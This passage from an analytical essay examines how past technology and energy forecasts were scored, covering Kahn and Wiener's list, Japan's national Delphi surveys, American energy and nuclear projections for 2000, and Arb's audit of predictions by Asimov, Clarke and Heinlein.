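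The first three rows cover the same hundred entries, so the differences between them must come from the rules and the people applying them. Albright's panel, for example, placed lasers among the four best forecasts, while Rantanen counted them as a failure, or at least as unclear, because people used lasers less than Kahn and Wiener had predicted. Both verdicts are defensible because the entry names eight uses, some of which became common while others, such as power transmission, did not. Counting the near misses in Hines's count as successes raises the success rate to 74 per cent. The same list was therefore between about 20 and 74 per cent right, depending on the scorer's strictness.

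The date of scoring also matters. Kay, writing shortly before 2000, counted appetite and weight control among the failures, along with new power sources for vehicles, such as storage batteries. Effective weight-loss drugs and large numbers of battery-powered cars have since arrived, about twenty years after the deadline. They still count as failures for 2000, but they differ from human hibernation, which has not arrived at all. Albright's scale made this distinction with separate marks for "Not Yet" and "Oops", but the share of entries that passed does not show it.

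Mullins's audit tested at most twenty of the hundred innovations, because at least twelve of its 32 forecasts come from other parts of the book. Eleven of those twelve concern population, work or economic output, including the share of black residents in several American cities and the hours Americans would work. The twelfth was that armies would use holograms for satellite reconnaissance. Only two of the twelve, those on working hours and holograms, counted as right.

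The 30 per cent window also works differently from Albright's rule. For a forecast made in 1967 about 2000, it runs from 1990 to 2010. Mullins's researchers accepted the hologram forecast because a company was selling holographic maps to military customers in 2010. Albright's panel could not have counted those sales, because it was judging what had happened in the twentieth century. Innovations that arrive before the window opens fail, as they did among the RAND forecasts. Kahn and Wiener said that most of their hundred innovations would probably come "long before" 2000, but one that arrived in 1985 would have failed Mullins's test.

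For some of the population and labour forecasts, this way of recording errors hides what went wrong. Kahn and Wiener predicted that 42 per cent of American women would be in the labour force in 2000. Mullins's researchers found that the rate had reached 42 per cent in 1968 and recorded the forecast as 32 years early. By 2000 the rate was close to 60 per cent. It had risen from about 33 per cent in 1948 to 41 per cent in 1967, and at that pace it would have reached about 56 per cent by 2000. Kahn and Wiener expected the rise to stop, but it continued for another thirty years. Their transport forecasts had the opposite problem, because they relied on a trend that was about to stall.

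## Japan's national technology surveys since 1971

Japan's government has run a Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, each time looking some thirty years ahead. These surveys are much larger than RAND's one-time expert survey, which outsiders checked half a century later. Panels of experts have checked Japan's old rounds since the early 1990s. No other country has kept up such a series. Cuhls (2016) writes in *Shaping the Future* that most countries lost interest in national forecasting in the 1970s because their forecasters had not foreseen the oil shock. Officials in Japan, which has little oil of its own, concluded instead that they needed to update their forecasts regularly.

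### The first survey and its check

The first survey had 644 topics and 2,482 respondents. Each topic was a short statement of something that might happen by 2000, such as a worldwide reservation system for transport and hotels. Over two rounds, experts estimated when each would happen, and the median answer became the forecast date.

Two decades later, expert panels judged whether 530 of the topics had come true. NISTEP's *The Fifth Technology Forecast Survey* (1992) gives the results for the survey's five sections. (NISTEP, the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, is a government institute that took over the surveys with the fifth round.)

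| Section | Topics assessed | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Fully | Fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 96 | 40 | 35 | 21 | 42% | 78% |
| Health and medical care | 73 | 21 | 36 | 16 | 29% | 78% |
| Food and agriculture | 92 | 22 | 45 | 25 | 24% | 73% |
| Social development | 119 | 23 | 47 | 49 | 19% | 59% |
| Industry and resources | 150 | 41 | 30 | 79 | 27% | 47% |
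| All | 530 | 147 | 193 | 190 | 28% | 64% |

The success rate usually quoted is 64 per cent, but more than half of those successes were only partial. Only 28 per cent of topics were fully realised. The health and industry sections had almost the same share of fully realised topics, but health is 31 percentage points ahead when partly realised topics are included.

NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997) lists several reasons why a topic could be partly realised. The topic might combine two developments of which only one had happened, set a requirement that engineers had met only in part, or contain a vague word, so that the verdict depended on how one read it. The category therefore mixes partial successes with statements that nobody could judge.

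The choice of topics favoured the forecasters slightly. According to NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey*, a short summary of the 1992 report, the panels assessed topics due before 1991 and added topics due later that had already come true. A topic due in 1998 could therefore count only as a success. The 1997 report's breakdown by date puts 485 topics before 1991, which leaves at most 45 such additions. Without them, the rate would still be about 61 per cent.

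Differences in strictness between judges are a bigger worry. In 1996 new panels reassessed the first survey, this time covering 588 topics, and judged 26 per cent fully realised and, again, 64 per cent fully or partly realised. The overall shares barely changed, but many individual verdicts did. In health, the number of fully realised topics fell from 21 to 16, although the panel assessed ten more topics and medicine had had five more years to advance. In information, the number of unrealised topics rose from 21 to 37 although the panel assessed only nine more, so it must have reversed at least seven earlier verdicts. Few technologies disappear in five years, so it is more likely that the second group of experts was stricter.

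### Later surveys

The Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所) has long helped to run the surveys. Its 2011 study, *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査*, compares the first five surveys, each about twenty years after it was conducted.

| Survey published | Fully realised | Fully or partly realised |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 64% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% |
| 1982 | 20% | 71% |
| 1987 | 16% | 71% |
| 1992 | 10% | 68% |

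(The combined figure for 1977 is from NISTEP's 1997 report, since the institute's chart seems to show it as the partial rate by mistake.)

The combined rate held steady or rose slightly, but the share of topics that came fully true fell by almost two-thirds. The institute attributes this fall to later surveys having more topics about scientific understanding and the widespread use of technologies. Widespread use depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so panels often settle on "partly realised". But these two types together grew only from about 20 to 33 per cent of topics, and even if none of the extra ones had come fully true, the share that did would have fallen by only about four percentage points. Later topics were also more distant. Experts expected about a quarter of the 1971 topics in the near term, but under 2 per cent of the 1992 ones. Stricter judging may also have contributed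 to the fall.

Panels reassessed all five surveys in 2009, and Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70 per cent of topics had been fully or partly realised. The share of fully realised topics rises as a survey ages, but the unrealised share stays at roughly 30 per cent, which suggests that those topics either need many more decades or are no longer relevant.

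The most recent check, 未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), used a more careful method and also found that about 70 per cent of topics had been realised, again counting partial cases. Researchers looked for published evidence on 1,596 topics from the surveys of the 1990s and 2001, asked a network of experts about the doubtful ones, and left only the final verdicts to panels.

### Fields and reasons for failure

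Information technology did best on the strict measure, as computing did in Albright's audit of Kahn and Wiener. Energy and transport did worst. In the 1996 check, only about a quarter of the energy topics from each of the first two surveys had come even partly true. The panel left out 14 of the second survey's 32 space topics because they were neither due nor realised, which raised the success rate for space. Of the 18 it counted, 17 were at least partly realised.

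The panels attributed each failure to one of five causes: technical difficulty, cost, social obstacles, too little need, or the arrival of an alternative. Technical difficulty was by far the most common. Yokoo reports that it accounted for over three-quarters of the failures in medicine in all five surveys, but that cost mattered about as much as technical difficulty in energy, transport, construction and space.

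The energy forecasts in the second survey failed for the same reason. The organisers drew up the list soon after the oil crisis and filled it with substitutes for oil, such as liquefied coal. Respondents expected the effects of the crisis to last, but the price of oil settled and the substitutes were too expensive.

Failures due to an alternative are especially relevant to discontinuous change, because the forecasters foresaw a need but chose the wrong means of meeting it. These made up around 30 per cent of the communications failures in the fourth and fifth surveys, according to *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (横尾, 2010), the Japanese original of Yokoo's review. For example, the 1992 survey forecast an international network of ISDN lines, a digital version of the telephone network, for 2004, but by then the world had the internet. It is sometimes unclear which reason applies to a failure. The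 panels attributed the failure of electronic newspapers sent by broadcast signal to "low needs", but people did want to read newspapers on a screen and got them another way.

### Were the dates right?

The assessors did not compare forecast dates with actual ones, because they often could not tell what year a topic had come true. Sorting the results of the 1996 check by forecast date allows a rough test.

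| Forecast date | First survey: fully | First survey: fully or partly | Second survey: fully | Second survey: fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–85 | 37% | 76% | 40% (all up to 1985) | 87% (all up to 1985) |
| 1986–90 | 20% | 59% | 28% | 71% |
| 1991–95 | 9% | 35% | 16% | 54% |
| 1996–2000 | 9% | 26% | 7% | 30% |

Each forecast date was the median answer, so half of the respondents expected the topic to be realised by then. If they had been right as a group, roughly half of the topics dated 1991 to 1995 should have been realised by 1996. The second survey passes this test if partly realised topics count, but the first does not. If only fully realised topics count, both fall far short. Of the first survey's topics dated 1981 to 1985, 63 per cent were still not fully realised more than ten years after the forecast date.

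The 1997 report compares 382 topics that appeared in both the fifth and the sixth surveys, five years apart. Their forecast dates were on average 6.3 years later in the sixth survey, so experts expected a longer wait than they had five years before. The dates of 342 topics became at least three years later, and only two became earlier by as much. The comparison exaggerates the general delay, since organisers had little reason to ask again about something that had already arrived. It does show that experts tend to respond to a missed date by setting a later one. In 1977, for example, they expected that by 1993 there would be a way to stop cancers from spreading. Each later survey gave a later date, and the ninth, published in 2010, gave 2023 for a drug that would do this and 2032 for its general use.

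Other technologies arrived earlier than forecast. Yokoo found that, twenty years after each survey, panels judged that 20 to 30 per cent of the topics not yet due had already been at least partly realised. The share was much higher in the life sciences. Experts surveyed in 1992 expected 46 life-science topics to be realised in 2010 or later, but panels considered 29 of them at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics came early.

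Yokoo lists the 13 topics from the 1992 survey that arrived more than five years earlier than forecast, but the panels marked every one as only partly realised. The topics include the neural basis of human emotion and the causes of ageing. Almost any progress in research can count as partly explaining ageing, so these early arrivals are weaker evidence of underestimated progress than they seem.

Cloning is a much clearer case. In February 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from a body cell. Respondents to the sixth survey, who had answered just before the announcement, forecast that livestock would be cloned this way in 2015. The experts surveyed in 1971 had come closer, forecasting a similar technique for laboratory animals in 2000. According to the Japanese version of Yokoo's review, however, the 1971 date means only that about half of the experts thought cloning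 possible in the long run.

Like Gordon and Helmer, Yokoo worries that a median can hide a far-sighted minority, and concludes that Delphi surveys are generally unsuited to predicting discontinuous advances. Repeating the questions in a second round adds to the problem. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that the second round narrowed the spread of dates for about half of the topics and pushed the forecast back by two or three years for about a fifth. But Yokoo does not show that a minority in the sixth survey expected cloning soon, and if nobody did, combining the answers differently would not have helped.

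### Forecasts that steer research

A government may help make a forecast come true by publishing it. Cuhls, whose German institute cooperated on the fifth and sixth surveys, says that the Japanese government wanted from the start to create a shared view of priorities and use it to guide industry. In 1972, for instance, ministries used the survey results to clearly signal to companies that they should bet on the fax machine. The link to policy has since become more formal. NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024), an outline of the twelfth survey, describes the survey as evidence for the government's science and technology plan and a reference for setting research targets.

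A forecast can also fail because people took it seriously. If officials dislike it or change their priorities, they may stop supporting the research. Cuhls counts such cases as successes for the survey and dismisses direct evaluation of the predictions as "nonsense".

This goes too far, because dropped support cannot explain most of the failures if the panels were right that the main cause was technical. NISTEP's respondents kept rating methods for stopping the spread of cancer as highly important, so a loss of official interest does not explain why those methods failed.

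It is harder to say how many successes the surveys helped to cause. If they strongly steered research, the topics that experts rated most important should have come true more often. They did, but mainly when partly realised topics are counted. In the first survey, 78 per cent of topics with an importance score above 90 were at least partly realised, against 32 per cent of those below 40. For full realisation, the figures were 24 and 16 per cent. Important problems also attract researchers without any official survey, so steering does not explain all of the difference.

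In *予測が実現した課題に関する科学技術白書の重要施策の推移*, the NISTEP researchers 岸本, 横尾 and 富澤 (2015) examined successful forecasts of network services, such as worldwide reservations and access to foreign databases. They searched a database of government policies for the services' origins and found no policies on the internet from before it arrived in Japan in the 1990s. Government laboratories had worked on computers and electronics much earlier, and the researchers think this work helped prepare the way. Still, the forecasts came true largely through a network that Japanese policy had not planned. Cuhls also mentions that, according to an evaluation made around the time of the tenth survey, policymakers did not know about the surveys at all, which would limit how much the surveys could steer policy.

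### Technologies that had no committee

Even effective steering can only help the topics on the list. Experts in each field chose and worded those topics, so a technology outside the existing fields had nobody to propose it. The lists also changed slowly. Of the 1,072 topics in the sixth survey, 380 were unchanged from the fifth and 233 were revisions of old ones. Yokoo accepts that the surveys may have missed important technologies altogether, but the official assessments do not count such omissions.

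A committee could sometimes get around this limit, as the network services show. The information section of 1971 included topics about what society would need as well as about equipment, so its experts could describe booking a foreign hotel by computer without knowing what kind of network would carry the booking. The 1992 topic on ISDN, in contrast, specified the wrong network.

For *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010), NISTEP mixed 135 experts from the sciences and humanities in twelve panels, and numbered the panels instead of naming them so that existing disciplines would not limit the discussion. In the tenth survey, respondents also rated how discontinuous each topic was. For the eleventh, according to The Tokyo Foundation, NISTEP built software that searches the websites of about 300 universities and companies daily for early signs of change. The ninth survey looks ahead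 to 2040, so it is too soon to say whether the mixed panels chose better topics.

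## Forecasts of American energy use and nuclear power

Japan's assessors often had trouble deciding whether a vaguely worded topic had come true. Forecasts of energy use are easier to check because they predict quantities that governments later measured. American forecasters of the 1960s and early 1970s extrapolated some of the steadiest trends in any field, and those trends broke soon afterwards.

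### Seven per cent a year

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Energy Center Site Survey-1975* (1976) reported that the American electricity industry had doubled its output in almost every decade since 1900, which is growth of about 7 per cent a year. The United States generated about 1.5 trillion kilowatt-hours in 1970. A forecaster that year who assumed another thirty years of such growth would have multiplied this output by 1.07³⁰, or about 7.6, and predicted 11.7 trillion kilowatt-hours for 2000.

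The United States generated about 3.8 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2000, two and a half times as much as in 1970. Growth averaged 3.1 per cent a year, four percentage points below the forecast rate, and over thirty years that difference made the forecast three times actual output. The forecast was almost exactly right in 1973, but output then took until about 2000 to double.

*What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), a review of American energy forecasts for 2000, describes how Chauncey Starr extrapolated the share of the country's energy used to generate electricity. The share had been growing by 2.6 per cent a year, which would bring it to 50 per cent in 2000. It was actually 33 per cent. Starr did not consider where the growth would have to stop, an obvious flaw given that the same curve would reach 100 per cent by about 2027.

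### The Atomic Energy Commission's forecasts

The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, started out too optimistic. In the 1950s, according to Time magazine, it predicted 2 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1960, and later admitted that the country would be lucky to have 0.75. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor.)

The commission's next major forecast, published in 1962, was too low for 1980. According to Buck, a historian at the Department of Energy, it projected 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by that year, and the actual figure was about 52. Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, add that the report's estimate for 2000, which it described as optimistic, was that nuclear plants could supply up to two-thirds of the country's electricity.

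A boom in orders then made the report's forecast look low. In December 1963 a New Jersey utility announced that it would buy a reactor from General Electric at a fixed price. It expected the reactor to be cheaper to run than a conventional plant. Within four years, utilities had ordered 75 large nuclear plants with a total capacity of over 45 gigawatts, more than the commission had forecast for 1980. The magazine Resources noted at the end of 1967 that the commission had consistently raised its long-range projection.

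Gielecki and Hewlett report in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* that by 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission expected between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. Oak Ridge National Laboratory gives the lowest figure in the commission's 1974 forecast and the reduced figure that the commission's successor, the Energy Research and Development Administration, published a year later. GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, reported what the government expected just before the Three Mile Island reactor accident in March 1979.

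| Date | Forecaster | Nuclear capacity forecast for 2000 | Multiple of the actual 98 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Atomic Energy Commission | 825 to 1,500 gigawatts | 8 to 15 |
| 1974 | Atomic Energy Commission, lowest figure | 850 gigawatts | 9 |
| 1975 | Energy Research and Development Administration | 625 gigawatts | 6 |
| Before March 1979 | US government | 340 gigawatts | 3.5 |

The errors were so large partly because two overestimates compounded. A forecaster who expected electricity output to grow by 7 per cent a year would have forecast three times the actual total for 2000. If the same forecaster also expected nuclear plants to supply two-thirds of it, when they actually supplied about a fifth, the nuclear figure would be about ten times too high, which is well within the commission's 1972 range.

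Because forecasters assumed exponential growth, they also expected most of the construction near the end of the period. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites an official forecast of 1,200 gigawatts by 2000. Almost 700 of those were to be added in the 1990s, but capacity fell slightly in that decade.

The boom in orders was poor evidence of what nuclear power cost. Gielecki and Hewlett say that the manufacturers who sold the early fixed-price plants absorbed large unexpected costs. Utilities had therefore been responding to prices below the real cost of construction, and forecasters who extrapolated from the orders repeated the mistake. The outlook for nuclear power became "a function of the optimism of the forecaster", as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put it, and it also depended on when the forecaster was writing.

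Utilities placed their last order of the century in 1978, and never completed any of the reactors they had ordered after 1973. The Three Mile Island accident came after the orders had stopped, so it can't have caused the collapse, though it led to stricter regulation and long shutdowns at existing plants. Gielecki and Hewlett attribute the lack of new orders to slower growth in demand, rising costs, complicated regulation, the unsolved problem of nuclear waste and local opposition. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, wrote in *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* that the "present nuclear era is drawing to a close".

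Craig and colleagues say that the commission designed its optimistic 1962 forecast to sell nuclear plants. But forecasters who were not promoting reactors made a similar mistake about energy as a whole.

### Total energy demand

In 2000, Americans used about 103 exajoules of energy from all sources (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). Craig and colleagues compared this figure with dozens of forecasts from the 1970s that the Department of Energy had collected, and found that it was at the very bottom of their range. Anyone who had judged the uncertainty by the spread of the forecasts would have considered such low use barely possible.

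In the last official forecast before the oil embargo of 1973, Walter Dupree and James West of the Interior Department predicted that the United States would use 201 exajoules of energy in 2000, nearly double the actual figure. They assumed growth of 3.6 per cent a year, close to the rate of the previous two decades. Their forecast was ordinary for its time. In *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000*, Lane (1977) collected 14 forecasts that assumed historical growth would continue, and their average was about 203 exajoules. Lane thought a range of about 127 to 158 was more likely, but even the bottom of that range was more than 20 per cent too high.

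| Forecast | Date | Main method | Energy use in 2000 | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future | 1963 | Economic and technical analysis, with judgement | 141 exajoules | 37% |
| Dupree and West | 1972 | Trend extrapolation | 201 exajoules | 95% |
| Dupree, revised | 1975 | Trend adjusted for prices and policy | 172 exajoules | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | Economic model | 168 exajoules | 63% |

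The oldest of these forecasts, by the research institute Resources for the Future, was the best. The institute assumed slower growth than the country experienced in the 1960s. Its forecast for 1980 was almost exactly right, but only because demand grew faster than predicted before the embargo and more slowly afterwards. Comparing the forecast with the 1980 figure alone would have missed both errors. Hans Landsberg, the study's lead author, pointed this out two decades later and wrote that a forecaster is "a captive of the time of writing". Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003), in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling*, praise Landsberg's review and complain that forecasters rarely look back at their own work.

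Given this record, Craig and colleagues advise planners to explore several scenarios rather than rely on one forecast. Royal Dutch Shell had done so before the embargo. Its scenarios ranged from trouble-free growth in oil production to political limits on production, and highlighted the growing market power of a few producing countries. As a result, Shell's managers could respond more readily when the embargo came.

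### What changed after 1973

Before the embargo, American energy use had risen in step with the economy, and forecasters generally assumed this would continue. Energy had been cheap for decades, so companies and households had little reason to save it. The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 gave them a reason to save, and the government began to set efficiency standards.

Economic growth also slowed, but this explains only a small part of the error. Between 1973 and 2000 the economy grew to about 2.3 times its 1973 size, while energy use rose by only about 30 per cent. If energy use had kept pace with the economy, the country would have used about 185 exajoules in 2000, not far below Dupree and West's 201. Most of their error therefore came from assuming that a larger economy would need proportionally more energy.

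Higher prices were an important cause of the break, but a correct price forecast would not have been enough to predict it. Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson's 1979 model used roughly correct prices for oil and electricity in 2000 but still overestimated consumption by more than 60 per cent. Craig and colleagues report that models of this type give the right consumption only with prices several times higher than the real ones. A likely reason is that the models left out the new technology that high prices encouraged. A factory that replaces a wasteful furnace because oil is expensive won't bring back the old one when oil becomes cheap again.

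### Ascher and assumption drag

*Forecasting* (Ascher, 1978) examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. Its main finding was that accuracy depended mostly on a forecast's core assumptions about what drives the trend, and much less on the choice of method. A forecaster who wrongly assumes that energy use will keep pace with the economy will overestimate energy use, whether the method is a line drawn on graph paper or a model with a thousand equations.

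Ascher used the term "assumption drag" for forecasters' habit of relying on old core assumptions after new evidence has contradicted them. Population forecasts were a standard example. Demographers began assuming low birth rates in the 1930s, and many still did so well into the baby boom after the Second World War.

The energy forecasts for 2000, which could not be checked until long after Ascher wrote, fit the finding about methods well. Dupree's revised trend and Hudson and Jorgenson's economic model had little in common technically, but their results differed by only 4 exajoules. Craig and colleagues describe a more striking case at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which spent several years and millions of dollars on a model of future energy supply. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar, reproduced the model's results almost exactly with a hand calculator and some of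 its main input assumptions.

Lane's survey of methods suggests one way old assumptions persisted. Forecasters who based energy demand on population or economic growth usually took their projections of that growth from someone else. When they used a panel of experts, the experts had presumably extrapolated too. A forecaster could therefore improve the energy model without examining the assumptions that mattered most.

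The official nuclear forecasts also show assumption drag after 1973. The government cut its forecast for 2000 from at least 850 gigawatts to 625 and then 340, but each new figure was still several times too high. However, forecasters at the time would have found it hard to know how far to cut. National energy use fell in 1974 and 1975, then rose to a record in 1979, so a forecaster in the late 1970s could reasonably have thought the fall was temporary.

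Before the trend broke, prompt updating made forecasts worse. Forecasters who raised their estimates in response to the rapid growth of the 1960s were less accurate than Resources for the Future had been in 1963. The nuclear forecasts of the early 1970s likewise reflected the latest orders. "Use current assumptions" is good advice only once the trend has changed and the forecaster can tell that the change will last. Ascher did not claim to have solved this problem, and he doubted that long-range forecasts would become much more accurate, because society changes in ways that nobody anticipates.

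### Forecasters who expected slower growth

Some people did expect the break. The best known is Amory Lovins, who published a "soft path" scenario in *Foreign Affairs* in 1976. He argued that the United States could meet its needs with far less energy by using it more efficiently, and could replace fossil and nuclear fuels with renewable sources. Craig and colleagues found that the scenario matched energy use at the end of the century almost exactly.

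The match is less close in detail. Lovins's scenario had energy use falling by 2000, but actual use was rising by 1.7 per cent a year then and had been only 87 exajoules in 1990. The scenario was also badly wrong about supply. Craig and colleagues put the share of renewables at 26 per cent in the scenario and 7 per cent in reality, though these figures are rough, since their shares for the different fuels do not add up to 100. The scenario had no nuclear power in 2000, when about a hundred reactors were running. Lovins had set out to show that a low-energy future was possible, which is a weaker claim than that it would happen.

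The Ford Foundation's Energy Policy Project had come equally close two years earlier, with a zero-growth scenario that put energy use in 2000 at about 105 exajoules. But this was one of three alternatives, and another assumed that historical growth would continue, so the project took the possibility of a stall seriously but did not predict one. Lane left the zero-growth scenario out when averaging the forecasts that assumed conservation, so the average excluded one of the most accurate opinions, as in the RAND survey.

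Planners at the time would have had difficulty identifying these forecasters as the best, because experts' ratings mostly reflected which side of the energy debate the experts were on. In the early 1980s, Martin Greenberger and colleagues asked nearly 200 energy experts to grade the major studies of the previous decade from A to E. For quality of analysis, Lovins's work averaged an E from experts who favoured growth and nuclear power, and an A− from those who favoured conservation and renewables. The Ford project averaged a D from the first group and an A− from the second.

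The planner also could not have just trusted whoever predicted a stall. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain's growth would end as its coal ran short, but he did not foresee that oil would provide another source of energy. Dozens of forecasts for 2000 also covered a wide range, so one of the lowest was bound to look accurate if demand turned out low.

Some of the arguments for slower growth, however, could be checked at the time without knowing future oil prices or which group of experts to believe. In the late 1970s, the California Energy Commission noticed that nearly every home in the Sacramento Valley already had air conditioning. Families buying their first air conditioner had been driving up demand, and few homes were left without one. The commission correctly concluded that growth in electricity use would slow. The forecast might still have been wrong if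 people had built much larger houses or kept them cooler, and the state's later efficiency standards helped make it come true.

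## The predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Science-fiction writers might be better than energy economists at anticipating discontinuities, because their work involves imagining unfamiliar worlds. In 2022 the research group Arb checked several hundred predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the audit in response to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future and warned against looking only at people who became famous for being right.

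In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky says he vaguely remembered people talking about the "Big Three" of science fiction, searched for the phrase and used the names that came up. All three thought a lot about technology but were famous for their stories, which Arb left out. Choosing them is fairer than choosing people famous for their predictions, but it may still be slightly biased. Stories that events soon made ridiculous were less likely to become classics, so the Big Three may have had better judgement about the future than most other science fiction writers.

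### What Arb counted

Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and took about eight weeks to find and score the predictions. The scorers marked each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". They also rated its difficulty as 1 (already generally known), 2 (agreed on by experts), 3 (speculative but on trend), 4 (above trend or oddly detailed) or 5 (no trend to go on). The audits of RAND's survey and of Kahn and Wiener's list had no such rating, so they could not distinguish between forecasts that departed from a trend and forecasts that followed one.

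Karnofsky used only predictions for at least thirty years ahead and left ambiguous cases and near misses out of his percentages. The second percentage column below includes them in the total.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, without the middle group | Right, out of all | Right among the difficult (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 28 |
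| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 28 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 18 |

Only 74 of these 458 predictions, about one in six, rated a 4 or 5. When writing non-fiction, even science-fiction writers mostly extended existing trends or repeated what experts already believed.

The examples below illustrate the range. Arb's scorers judged the predictions by Asimov and Clarke. Wright (2007), a science-fiction writer, judged Heinlein's in *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions*, which assesses a list that Heinlein published in the early 1950s.

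| Writer | Made | About | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 1964 | 2014 | Only unmanned ships will have landed on Mars | Hit |
| Asimov | 1964 | 2014 | People will read documents and books on telephone screens | Hit |
| Asimov | 1964 | 2014 | Ground vehicles will increasingly travel a foot or two above the surface | Failure |
| Asimov | 1964 | 2014 | Three-dimensional television in transparent cubes | Failure |
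| Clarke | 1950 | 2000 | Unmanned orbiting craft will be the first to survey the planets | Hit |
| Clarke | 1964 | 2000 | Satellites will let people reach friends anywhere without knowing where they are | Hit |
| Clarke | 1960 | 2010 | Fusion-powered factories will extract metals from the sea | Failure |
| Clarke | 1986 | 2019 | Ordinary passengers will fly at twice the speed of sound | Failure |
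| Heinlein | 1950 | 2000 | A personal telephone will fit in a handbag | Hit |
| Heinlein | 1950 | 2000 | Nobody will have created life in a laboratory | Hit |
| Heinlein | 1950 | 2000 | Explorers will find intelligent life on Mars | Failure |
| Heinlein | 1950 | 2000 | Medicine will conquer cancer, the common cold and tooth decay | Failure |

Asimov's forecast about Mars is impressive next to the RAND survey of the same year, whose description of 2000 included people landing there. The forecast about artificial life shows how much a forecaster's record depends on the scoring rules. Wright credits Heinlein with foreseeing that nobody would create life by 2000, while Mullins credits RAND's experts with predicting that someone would, because a synthetic cell was made in 2010.

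### Missing dates and vague statements

Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb assumed one, usually by applying the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. In 1960 Clarke wrote that surgeons would certainly operate a world away from their patients one day, but he set no deadline. Arb assumed a date of 1997 and marked the prediction wrong because remote surgery was rare. Clarke also wrote in the same book that "we may one day have machines" that assemble solid objects from the atoms upwards. Arb assumed the same date and counted this as a correct forecast of 3D printing, although Clarke had said only that such machines were possible.

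At least one of the stated dates also looks wrong. Karnofsky lists Clarke's remark that robots would be all over Mars "before this story is twice its present age" as a 1949 prediction about 1983. If the story dates from 1949 and its age had doubled by 1983, Clarke must have made the remark in 1966. The forecast would then cover 17 years, not 34, and would fall short of Karnofsky's thirty-year minimum.

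Many of Clarke's entries come from one 1986 book about life in 2019. One sentence lists jobs that robots will do, and Arb scored each job separately. It counted undersea exploration, heavy construction, crime fighting and nuclear plant inspection as right and companionship as wrong, so one general idea about robots produced four successes. Arb also counted as right a remark that people should start worrying about the values of military robots, though the scorer noted that it was "almost too vague to mean anything". Some failures rest on equally weak evidence. Arb counted "stratocruisers" as a failed forecast of flying cars because of a simile about teenagers who steal them and a passing mention of traffic accidents.

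The difficulty ratings, which matter most for discontinuous change, are also doubtful. Asimov's and Clarke's difficult predictions did slightly better than their others, although one would expect bold predictions to fail more often than safe ones, as Heinlein's did. Hindsight may explain this, since the scorers knew the outcomes, and an odd detail looks more impressive if it came true. One of Clarke's failed predictions, an "antideath" hormone treatment that a character begins in 2002, has a difficulty of 1, the rating for things already generally known.

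In a passage written as if from the future, the 1986 book described 1973 to 1993 as two decades without tangible progress in space exploration. Arb marked this difficult prediction right, but 13 of the 20 years had already passed by 1986. Arb's verdict also makes sense only for human spaceflight, because the probe Voyager 2 flew past Neptune in 1989.

Arb's method started from what the writers had predicted, so it could not detect developments they had missed. In a review of Asimov's 1964 predictions, Scientific American pointed out that even he had not foreseen the internet. Clarke was more alert to this problem than most forecasters, and once drew up a table of expected and unexpected inventions.

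### One sentence, two verdicts

Heinlein's list begins with the claim that "Interplanetary travel is waiting at your front door — C.O.D." (cash on delivery), and that it would be yours when you paid for it. *Why Was Heinlein So Wrong?* (2012) dismisses this with "Nope". Arb took it to mean commercial trips for ordinary customers and also marked it wrong. Wright thought Heinlein meant that the only remaining obstacle was cost, not technology, and judged the prediction accurate because governments had paid for robot probes but not for human expeditions.

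Heinlein's comments support both readings. In 1966 he wrote that "now we are paying for it and the cost is high", which suggests he had government programmes in mind. But he also expected space travel to be cheap by the end of the century, and the original article discussed old people moving to the Moon for their health. Arb's reading seems slightly more natural in that context.

Changing this one verdict would raise Heinlein's score only from 19 out of 60 to 20 out of 60, or from 32 to 33 per cent. How near misses are counted makes a much larger difference. Wright, who set out to defend Heinlein's predictions as "both bold and accurate" on the whole, gave only six of the twenty an A or a B. That is 30 per cent, close to Arb's figure. Adding the five that got a C, the grade for a close miss, brings the total to 55 per cent. In Asimov's case, Gizmodo suspected that people's views of his accuracy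 depend on whether they are fans.

### Karnofsky's verdict

Karnofsky found Asimov quite impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein "pretty unserious and inaccurate". He called the three together mediocre but not hopeless, and their record "fine". Leech (2022) reached much the same conclusion in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Arb's report on the audit. Karnofsky admits there is no clear benchmark for a good record, so the verdict depends on how hard the reader thinks the predictions were to make.

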